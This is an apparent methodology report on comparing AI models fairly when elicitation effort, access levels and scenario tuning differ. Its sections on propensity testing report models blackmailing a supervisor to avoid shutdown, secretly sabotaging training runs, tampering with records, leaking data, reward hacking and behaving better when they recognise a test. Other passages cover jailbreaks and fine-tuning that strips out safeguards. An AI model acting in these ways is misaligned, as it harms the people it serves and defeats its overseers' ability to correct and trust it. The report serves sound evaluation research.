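The earliest signs of poor elicitation appear in transcripts. They include answers in the wrong format, attempts to use tools that don't exist, requests for help from an absent user, and work submitted unchecked with most of the token budget left. If these are much more common in one model's failed runs than in the other's, the setup needs more work before the models are compared.

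METR expects success to be near 100% on the easiest tasks and to fall steadily as tasks get harder, so failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Scores that vary widely across repeated runs of the same task are also suspicious, because a crashing tool or ambiguous instructions can cause them.

Evaluators can also check how unsuccessful runs end. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models feedback, 39% of the unsuccessful runs on TerminalBench stopped because the tokens ran out, and some of these might have succeeded with more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1% of the unsuccessful runs stopped for that reason, and nearly all ended because the model kept submitting the same answer.

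The budget curve gives a more exact test. Let S(B) be the share of tasks solved within B tokens. Evaluators can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by noting when each success came. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the curve is still rising at the limit as

[S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 counts as nearly flat. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models examined on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

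Suppose model A solves 60.0% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 60.2% within 10 million, while model B solves 48% and then 54%. A's slope is about 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and B's is about 20. A leads by about 6 points at the 10-million-token limit, but if both continued at the same rate, one more doubling would bring B almost level with A.

The slope of a model's score against its token budget can mislead in either direction. METR saw no clear plateau for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at 8 million tokens, so it repeated the test with 32 million, and the result barely changed. On HealthBench, raising the token limit added almost nothing, but splitting the same budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of answers that passed a fixed threshold from 50% to 78%. An evaluator who finds a flat curve should try at least one other way of spending the budget before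 concluding that the model has reached its limit.

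## Matching access to the systems compared

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but most evaluators can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, often with safeguards running. When evaluators compare the two, part of the difference in scores may come from what each developer allowed them to do.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the freedom to train the model further. Black-box access can be given with safeguards on or off, so comparisons of risk need a finer division.

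| Access | What testers can do | Claims it can bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | Use the product as customers do | Capability: refusals and filters lower the score |
| Interface with filters off | Prompt the model without the provider's outer filters | Capability, if the model itself still refuses; safeguards, because the product looks weaker than it is |
| Helpful-only version | Prompt a version trained not to refuse | Safeguards and propensity, because customers use a different version |
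| Fine-tuning through the provider | Train the model on their own examples, within the provider's rules | Capability, if the other model can't be fine-tuned |
| Full weights | Run, inspect and change the model privately | Capability, for the same reason |

Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who have only the public product can't measure capability reliably. The product's safeguards hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests can leave too few results to draw statistically sound conclusions. Developers sometimes give trusted testers more access. OpenAI has said that the UK AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on OpenAI models with the cyber filters off, to measure their underlying capability.

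Testing a helpful-only version of a model removes more obstacles than switching off filters, but perhaps not all of them. Redwood Research argues that training a model not to refuse should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the developer can include some dangerous tasks in the training. This training may not remove sandbagging on a few important tasks, so testers may also have to fine-tune the model on the kind of task they want to measure.

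Time and information also count as access. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model can test the same version for months. Evaluators may be able to ask for more access under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the code provides for adequate access for outside evaluators, such as access to a model's internal activity and to the versions with the fewest safety measures.

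### When refusals hide capability

In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI gave cyber and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and to leading closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

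The same article puts GLM-5.2 a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. The cyber comparison with Opus can't come from a full run of SaferAI's benchmark, and Opus's refusals are evidence about its safeguards, not its ability.

An evaluator has to decide how to score refusals, and the decision can reverse the ranking. Suppose a closed model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 45 of the other 60, while an open-weight model refuses none and solves 60. If refusals count as failures, the closed model scores 45% and trails by 15 points. If the refused tasks are excluded from its score, the closed model scores 75% and leads by 15 points. The 75% may be too high, because a model is likely to refuse the most openly offensive tasks, which may also be the hardest.

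A range is more honest. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share q of the rest, its score without refusals would lie between

(1 − r)q and (1 − r)q + r.

The closed model's range in the example is 45% to 85%. The open-weight model's 60% falls inside it, so these results can't show which model is more capable.

Refusals are harder to notice when a system passes the refused request to another model. When its safeguards flagged a request, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could send it to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Most evaluators used Anthropic's programming interface, which returned a refusal unless they enabled the switch. Some evaluators chose a "pure" test of Fable 5 alone, and others chose a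 "practical" test of the system with its refusals and substitutions.

Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Even so, Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model, on almost every coding test, so the substitution lowered its scores little. If the refused trials had counted as failures instead, its Terminal-Bench score could have fallen by as much as 20.9 points. Outside evaluators could not avoid this problem by testing Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

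Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat two closed models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop working attacks. Before concluding that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws, a reader would need to know which filters were active for the closed models and whether any of Fable 5's answers came from Opus 4.8.

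UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. The two open-weight models also matched the same closed models when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million per task. However, the testers did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models, and UK AISI says it probably underestimated them slightly, so the true lag may be a little shorter than the published one.

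### When prompting makes an open-weight model look safe

Testing an open-weight model with prompts alone can make it look safer than it is, because an attacker can cheaply train its refusals away. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of versions with their safeguards removed are already available on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, so an attacker may not even need to do the training. A low attack success rate from prompting therefore applies only to attackers who use neither option.

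In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models with and without their safeguards, using two open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap in dangerous capability between the two versions grew with model size. Testing only the released versions would therefore understate the danger of large models more than that of small ones, which could distort a ranking even if every model in it were open-weight.

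*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI study, tested models with and without fine-tuning. It compared DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. When the researchers asked directly for harmful help, the models refused almost every time, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Under about a dozen jailbreak prompts, R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the others, although the differences depended heavily on the prompt. Every model the researchers fine-tuned to stop refusing scored above 80%.

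R1's apparent weakness therefore mattered only against attackers who relied on prompts. But the results don't show that the fine-tuned models were equally dangerous, because their scores were all too near the top of the scale to differ much, and the score measured how specific and convincing an answer was, not whether it would work. One fine-tuned version of R1 scored over 93% but had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers.

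The fine-tuning was also unequal. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1, but their jailbreak tests also included the full model. The number of harmful training examples varied fiftyfold between models, partly because the companies screened training data differently. Murphy and colleagues add that a simple filter on the closed models' answers would have stopped these attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could add such a filter at any time, but DeepSeek can't add one to copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

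### Developers who test their rivals

Developers often publish comparisons between their own models and a competitor's, although they have fuller access to their own model and a commercial interest in the result. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model performed significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on software tasks CAISI had written.

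In September 2026, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is good evidence that a person with only simple techniques would get more harmful help from GLM-5.3, but weaker evidence about stronger attackers. Someone running GLM-5.3 privately could remove its refusals altogether, so the 64% figure understates how often they could get harmful help. Someone attacking Claude could adapt to its defences when simple techniques fail.

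OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. One was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. The other was whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

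In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss the way a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. They put much less effort into eliciting the capabilities of the other models.

| Model | How testers dealt with refusals | Extra training for dangerous tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
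| gpt-oss-120b | Trained it until it refused almost nothing | Biology training with a web browser; cyber training with a command line and browser |
| Open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Used jailbreaks and repeated sampling | None |
| OpenAI o3 (closed) | Used a helpful-only version for biology; used the ordinary version for cyber, where it refused 0.7% of the time | None |

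The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model on the biology tests, though often by a small margin. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

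The unequal training biases this comparison against OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk. The rival models received no fine-tuning, so their scores probably fall further below what an attacker could achieve with them than gpt-oss's scores do, which makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it is. Wallace and colleagues make the same argument, acknowledging that they underestimated the rivals and that most differences in set-up favoured their own model.

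OpenAI also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing, with the released versions of its rivals. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the same level. The models received similar treatment, so this comparison doesn't err toward overstating the relative risk of gpt-oss. If fine-tuning helped gpt-oss more than it would help the rivals, attackers would gain more from the release than these scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues couldn't measure this because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss.

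A large hidden difference seems unlikely. Most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology came from no longer refusing and from using the browser, and the researchers partly accounted for both when they tested the rival models. They used jailbreaks where those models refused. To approximate R1 with browsing, they tested a commercial research tool believed to run on R1.

Any shortfall in testing gpt-oss itself, however, would make it look safer and so favor the claim that it stayed below the High level. Wallace and colleagues say that they used fairly simple scaffolds and small training sets, and that attackers might do better. In cyber, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, which matched or beat it on every test. This supports the claim that gpt-oss was no stronger than o3, especially as gpt-oss had received extra cyber training for the study, but it doesn't show whether gpt-oss was ahead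 of other open-weight models in cyber.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI gave rivals' models more weight in this decision than in its earlier releases, and some safety rules formally make them a factor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer had released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI had to confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

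The EU's code has two provisions of this kind. Its commitment to protect models from theft does not apply to a model less capable than at least one that anyone can download. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers can also skip outside evaluation for a model already proven comparably safe.

To rely on such a clause, a developer has to show that its own model is no more dangerous than the rival's. A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so a high score shows that the rival's model is capable even if the developer put little effort into testing it. A low score for the developer's own model could be the result of poor elicitation, so the developer needs something closer to an upper bound. That means testing a helpful-only version of the model, fine-tuning it on dangerous tasks and using testers at least as skilled as the likely attackers.

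Suppose a developer tests its own model through the public interface and a rival model with its refusals trained away. Its own model scores 50 and the rival scores 55. The developer could claim that its model is less capable and qualifies for the exemption. That claim is false if its model would score 65 without refusals. OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss was safer because the extra effort went into its own model.

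One reliable jailbreak shows that a rival's safeguards are weak, but a failed attack on the developer's own system doesn't show that its safeguards are strong. A developer that promises to stay more protective than its rival therefore has to attack its own system harder than the rival's.

The developer also has to check who can use the rival model. In August 2026, Axios reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and give only selected security partners access under controlled conditions. During those two weeks, the developer could not have used GLM-5.3 to justify an exemption based on models that anyone can download, however well the model scored.

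Comparing a model with its rivals can't establish whether releasing it is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of open-weight releases could each add little risk but together bring open models to a dangerous level. A developer that uses a rival's model as a baseline should therefore also report how close its own model comes to a fixed danger threshold.

### Choosing a common level

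To support a claim about capability, the evaluator lists the kinds of access available for each model and uses the highest level they share. If one model is closed and the other is open-weight, this might mean comparing a helpful-only version of the closed model with a version of the open-weight model that has been trained not to refuse. If the closed model's developer offers only an interface with the filters off, the evaluator prompts both models and counts the refusals that remain. The evaluator also gives both models the same testing time and checks on a few pilot tasks that the logs record each refusal and which model produced each answer.

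If one model allows deeper access, the evaluator can also test it at that level and report the result separately. Any gain over the shared level shows how much the shared-level test may be missing for that model, but not how much the other model would have gained from deeper access.

For a safeguard claim, the evaluator assumes the same attacker for both systems and lets that attacker use whatever each developer makes available. This includes changing the weights of an open-weight model, or using a closed model's public interface and any fine-tuning service the provider sells. For a propensity claim, the evaluator should normally test both systems as people will use them, since a helpful-only version may behave differently from the product.

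Sometimes the systems share no level of access that would answer the question. Suppose a closed model scores 55 with its filters off, and an open-weight model scores 50 with the same prompts and 58 after fine-tuning, but only the closed model's developer can fine-tune it. An accurate report would read: "The closed model scored 5 points higher when we prompted both models. Fine-tuning raised the open-weight model's score by 8 points. We could not fine-tune the closed model, so we do not know which model is more capable when fine-tuned."

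If refusals prevent a capability ranking, the report should give the range of possible scores. For the example with 40 refusals, it could read: "The open-weight model solved 60% of the tasks. The closed model solved 45% and refused 40%, so without refusals it might have solved between 45% and 85%. We cannot say which is more capable."

An evaluator can still rank two models tested with different levels of access if the one with less access scored higher. If a closed model scores 70 through its public interface and an open-weight model scores 58 after thorough fine-tuning, better access to the closed model would probably widen the gap. The evaluator can then report that the closed model was more capable on these tasks, provided the gap is too large to be explained by chance and the tests were otherwise alike.

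## Comparing how often models misbehave in test scenarios

To test a propensity claim, testers place the model in a scenario and count how often it does something it shouldn't, without attacking it or requesting anything harmful. The scenario might be a simulated company where the model handles email and learns that a manager plans to replace it. Most of the effort goes into writing the scenario and revising it until a model misbehaves, so testers can give two models the same scenario and still have put more effort into eliciting misbehavior from one of them.

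### What effort means when nobody asks for harm

The first draft of a test scenario often produces no misbehaviour. Testers then read the transcripts, change the scenario (for example, by adding a motive or closing off an easy way out) and run it again. Each round of rewriting is elicitation effort. The choice of model for these trial runs also matters, because testers keep the changes that made that model misbehave.

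AI models now do much of the work of testing other models for misbehaviour. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor model and a judge model. The auditor starts from a short brief, called a seed instruction, and simulates the users, colleagues and software tools that the tested model deals with. The judge reads the transcript and scores the behaviour. Elicitation effort includes the number of turns the auditor gets, because a longer conversation gives the tested model more chances to misbehave.

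Tested models can take different numbers of turns even when the auditor has the same turn budget for each. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, allowed the auditor 200 turns with each model. In runs that used the whole budget, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 146 turns and Mythos 5 a median of 196. If both had a 0.2% chance of misbehaving on each turn, GPT-6 Astra would misbehave in 25% of such runs and Mythos 5 in 32%.

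### How choosing a scenario creates a difference

Suppose testers have 20 scenarios and two models, A and B, that both misbehave 20% of the time on average. In each scenario, each model's misbehaviour rate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 40%, and A's rate gives no information about B's. The testers try the scenarios on A and keep the one where A misbehaves most.

If n rates are spread evenly between 0 and M, the chance that all of them fall below x is (x/M)^n. The expected value of the highest rate is therefore

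M × n / (n + 1).

With M at 40% and n at 20, A's expected rate in the chosen scenario is about 38%. B's is still 20%, because the testers chose the scenario without looking at B. A therefore appears to misbehave almost twice as often as B, even though the two models are equally bad. With 100 runs per model at those rates, the usual 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 30 percentage points, so the false difference would look statistically significant.

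A few tries are enough to create most of this bias. Keeping the worse of two scenarios raises A's expected rate to 27%, and keeping the worst of five raises it to 33%.

The bias is smaller if the models tend to misbehave in the same scenarios. If B had the same rate as A in half of the scenarios and an independent rate in the others, B's expected rate in the chosen scenario would be 29%, and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 9. Models from one developer probably share more weaknesses than models from different developers, so a scenario tuned on one Claude model may also make other Claude models misbehave unusually often.

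Testers who run each draft only a few times add a second error. Suppose A's true rate is 20% in all 20 scenarios and the testers run each one ten times. The worst-looking scenario will, by chance, show misbehaviour in about 45% of its runs on average, but the rate in new runs of that scenario will be about 20%.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) explains how unequal elicitation can also lead to a false conclusion about a model's motives. Testers write a scenario in which someone threatens to shut the model down, and they tune the scenario until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and misbehaviour falls. It might have fallen after any change, because they had tuned only the version with the threat. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the model was trying to preserve itself.

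### Agentic Misalignment and its successor

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, University College London, Harvard and the research institute Mila. According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, the study extended a finding from Anthropic's safety tests, in which Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tested 16 leading models in several scenarios, and models from across the industry took harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage.

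This history makes the study better at showing that the problem is widespread than at ranking models. If researchers pursue a scenario because a Claude model misbehaved in it, that selection should make Claude look worse than its rivals, but it can't easily explain why the rivals misbehaved too. Rankings of newer models on the blackmail scenario may be biased in Claude's favour, because Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in Claude.

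In a follow-up published the next year, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to search for new failures, then ran each resulting scenario 20 times per model. They were unusually open about selection, naming the models they had mainly used to develop each scenario.

| Behaviour counted | Scenario developed mainly on | Result for those models, out of 20 runs | Results for other models |
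| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretly sabotaging a training run | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 0, Gemini 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Tampering with records to hide a founder's fraud | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Opus 2 (GPT-5.2 was not in the final comparison) | 0 to 20 |
| Leaking confidential safety results | Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, after a first case from Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.7 3, Gemini 1, Opus 4.5 0 | 0 or 1 |

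In both the sabotage and leaking scenarios, the highest count came from a model that the researchers had used in development, as would be expected if they had kept scenarios in which that model misbehaved. The difference in leaking, 3 versus 0 in 20 runs, could easily be chance. Opus 4.5, which scored zero, leaked more often in earlier drafts of the scenario, where a human colleague had a more active part.

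In the fraud scenario, by contrast, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs and Opus 4.5 in only 2, although the researchers had done much of their development on Opus 4.5. Selecting scenarios during development would normally have raised Opus 4.5's rate, so it probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek V4 tampered more often.

Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. They also say that their rates across models are "biased by adverse selection". A low rate may only mean that they never found the version of the scenario that would have elicited the behaviour from that model.

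### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

Selection also complicates the comparisons from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI used 13 scheming scenarios designed with Apollo Research. In one, a supervisor gives the model access to a restricted tool only if the model promises not to use it. The model then finds that using the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the rates.

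OpenAI had developed almost all of these scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, particularly o3-mini. If this tuning carried over to related models, it should have made o3 and o4-mini look worse than Claude, but OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Perhaps the tuning didn't carry over, or perhaps OpenAI's models would have done better than Claude on neutral scenarios; the results are consistent with both explanations.

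Each model did especially well in some scenarios and especially badly in others. The choice of scenarios matters most when results vary this way. OpenAI warned that a few extreme scenarios could dominate an average, so it also reported the number of scenarios in which each model never schemed.

The test settings also caused problems for the comparison. Both companies relaxed some outer filters for the exercise. OpenAI tested Claude through the public interface, usually with reasoning switched on. In one test, models had to tutor a student without giving away the answer. OpenAI ran this test without the "developer message", a layer of instructions that its own models accept but Claude models don't. With that layer, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. Giving all the models the same inputs had therefore removed a protection that OpenAI's customers can use.

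OpenAI concluded that the results did not justify sweeping claims. It was exploring what the models might attempt, not estimating how often they would do it in real use.

### Comparisons by automated auditors

Automated auditors make it easy to run many scenarios on many models, which should reduce the influence of any one scenario. But two or more of the auditor, the judge and the seed instructions may come from the same developer.

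Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models on 181 seed instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best overall results and performed about equally well, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The comparison used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three to limit the influence of any one model. But both auditors came from the companies whose models did best, so it would help to test whether the ranking holds with an auditor from another company.

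The seeds are a more likely source of bias. Anthropic advises people who write seeds to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because those misbehave more readily. Seeds chosen this way may be hardest on models that resemble Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Anthropic has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it has had the chance to correct failures that Petri reveals. These two effects would bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* says the company has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

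The choice of auditor and what it knows can greatly affect the scores. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. It scored reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of this effect remained when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, so a paragraph of background can make a model that seemed well behaved look unreliable.

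The same change to a test scenario can also raise one model's score and lower another's. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, supplying a real codebase cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about three quarters for DeepSeek and multiplied them by about 3.6 for Grok. Each cell had only 20 runs, and Slater and colleagues treat differences between pairs as descriptive. Still, an evaluator who tested only with the codebase, or only without it, could have published a ranking that depended on that choice.

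| Comparison | Auditor | Judge | Source of scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | Anthropic's seed library |
| Slater and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3 | Auditors, working from a description of each behaviour |
| *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | For one test, the circumstances of the incident |

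The third comparison used one Anthropic model as both auditor and judge, although its targets included models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One part tested ten models in a reconstruction of the incident. The study included this scenario because of what Mythos 5 had done, so the results could make Mythos 5 look relatively bad even if nobody had tuned the scenario.

Changing the supporting models doesn't always matter much. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tested how often a small Qwen model encouraged self-harm under a method designed to elicit this. The rate was 99.5% when Google's Gemma 4 wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and 89.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both. The behaviour was very common in both cases, but a ten-point shift could easily reorder two similar models. (The next section deals with judges' errors.)

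There is better evidence that these tools can detect large differences. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used Petri to compare ordinary models with versions that had their refusals removed, as a positive control. With reliable auditors and judges, Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two almost perfectly. The paper also cites a finding from Petri's developers that absolute scores change with the mix of seeds, while relative scores remain informative. However, a tool that can distinguish a safe model from a deliberately weakened one may still be unable to rank two leading products.

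The scaffold can also change the order. *SNARE* (2026) measured how often coding agents did more than their users had authorised. The order of Claude Code and Codex reversed when the underlying model was changed from GLM-5 to MiniMax-M2.

### When models recognise the test

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and some models recognise this more often than others. Suppose models A and B each misbehave 20% of the time unless they recognise a test, in which case they never misbehave. If A recognises 10% of tests and B recognises 60%, A will misbehave in 18% of tests and B in 8%, although they misbehave equally often in real use.

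In Anthropic's January 2026 comparison, recent Claude models wrote much more often than Gemini 3 Pro that they might be in a test. Recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. That was more than any other model, and it also committed by far the most secret sabotage. It sabotaged the training in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. A model that thinks the situation is fictional might play along with the story, so an evaluator can't assume which way recognition biases a comparison.

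More realistic scenarios reduce the problem but can change what the test measures. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes cut recognition by a median of 47% on Claude models. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because the rewritten scenarios made the opportunity for misbehaviour less obvious and some models missed it.

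Studies also conflict on whether making tests more realistic changes how often models reward hack. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditors real system prompts, tools and codebases. Their measure of how well a test passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but reward hacking did not change significantly. When Slater and colleagues used the same resources, reward hacking fell in three of four pairs.

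Evaluators can at least report how often each model mentioned being tested, and give misbehaviour rates with and without those runs. This won't catch a model that recognises a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds a more direct check by asking models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 did about equally well, and both beat Opus 4.1 in one setting. A model's ability to spot tests when asked doesn't show how often it does so unprompted, but a large difference in ability between models would be a warning about comparing their misbehaviour rates.

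### Developing scenarios on each model in turn

To correct for selection, testers can develop one set of scenarios on model A and another on model B, with the same number of rewriting rounds and auditor turns for each. They then test both models on both sets, and on a third set that nobody has tuned on either model.

The table shows expected results when testers keep the worst of 20 scenarios for each model. In the first case, both models have misbehavior rates spread evenly from 0 to 40%. In the second, A really is worse, with rates from 0 to 60%.

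| Scenarios used for scoring | Equal models: A | Equal models: B | A worse: A | A worse: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developed on A | 38% | 20% | 57% | 20% |
| Developed on B | 20% | 38% | 30% | 38% |
| Average of the two sets | 29% | 29% | 44% | 29% |
| Not tuned on either | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Scenarios developed only on B would make B look worse even when A is the worse model. Averaging the two sets ranks the models correctly, but only the untuned set gives the right rates. The average exaggerates how often both models misbehave and, in the second case, the gap between them.

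If rates vary as they do for the equal models, an untuned set of 20 scenarios gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference, even with unlimited runs of each scenario. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 41 scenarios.

Untuned scenarios may also produce too little misbehaviour to compare. Slater and colleagues dropped resistance to shutdown from their study because it was so rare in pilot runs. As a compromise, *Propensity Inference* tested each revision on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen versions of the scenario, aiming for changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour. Testers can then find rare behaviour without fitting the scenario to one model.

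Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any developer. These would also address a problem that *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes: by default, Petri's auditor invents new details on every run, so two models given the "same" scenario may face different details. Like fixed attacks, fixed scenarios would eventually need replacing as developers adapted to them.

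Researchers who tune scenarios can reply that they never set out to rank models. A tuned scenario is still useful because it shows that a behaviour can occur, and a developer needs to know about a dangerous failure even if it took fifty drafts to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated training run in 11 of 20 attempts, and those transcripts show that it can do this, however the scenario was selected. Opus 4.5 never did so in the same scenario, but this is weaker evidence because Lynch and colleagues may have stopped revising the scenario once Gemini failed. They had developed it on both models, so this comparison is fairer than most of the others in their study. To claim that Opus 4.5 is less prone to sabotage, they would have to search as hard for a scenario in which it fails.

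## Calculating how far unequal effort could change a result

Readers of a finished comparison can calculate how much the testing that one system missed would have had to change the scores to overturn the result, even though it is too late to add that testing. If the records are good, readers may also be able to estimate what equal effort would have found.

The calculation is unnecessary if the less-tested system scored higher. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that giving that system a larger budget would not change the order. The methods below are for the harder case, in which the better-tested system scored higher.

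### Bounds on each score

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model scored S and better elicitation could plausibly add between l and u points, its fully elicited score lies between S + l and S + u. The ranking of two models holds if the higher-scoring model's interval lies entirely above the other's.

In the worked example at the start of the report, model A scored 55 after months of work and model B scored 35 after an afternoon. Suppose an evaluator thinks that more work could add at most 5 points to A's score and 15 to B's. A would then score between 55 and 60 and B between 35 and 50, so A would stay ahead. If B could gain up to 25 points, its range would be 35 to 60, and the evaluator could not tell which model would rank higher. The method is therefore only as reliable as the assumed gains. B's true shortfall in the example was 25, so an evaluator who assumed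 a maximum of 15 would have wrongly concluded that A was certain to stay ahead.

Sometimes the data limit the range of possible results, as with the refused tasks in the section on access. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a technical failure lost one of GPT's 500 responses, so its accuracy must be between 51.4% and 51.6%. With unequal elicitation, the data don't limit how much a score could rise, short of a perfect score, so the evaluator has to estimate the range from the gains that better elicitation produced on similar models and tasks.

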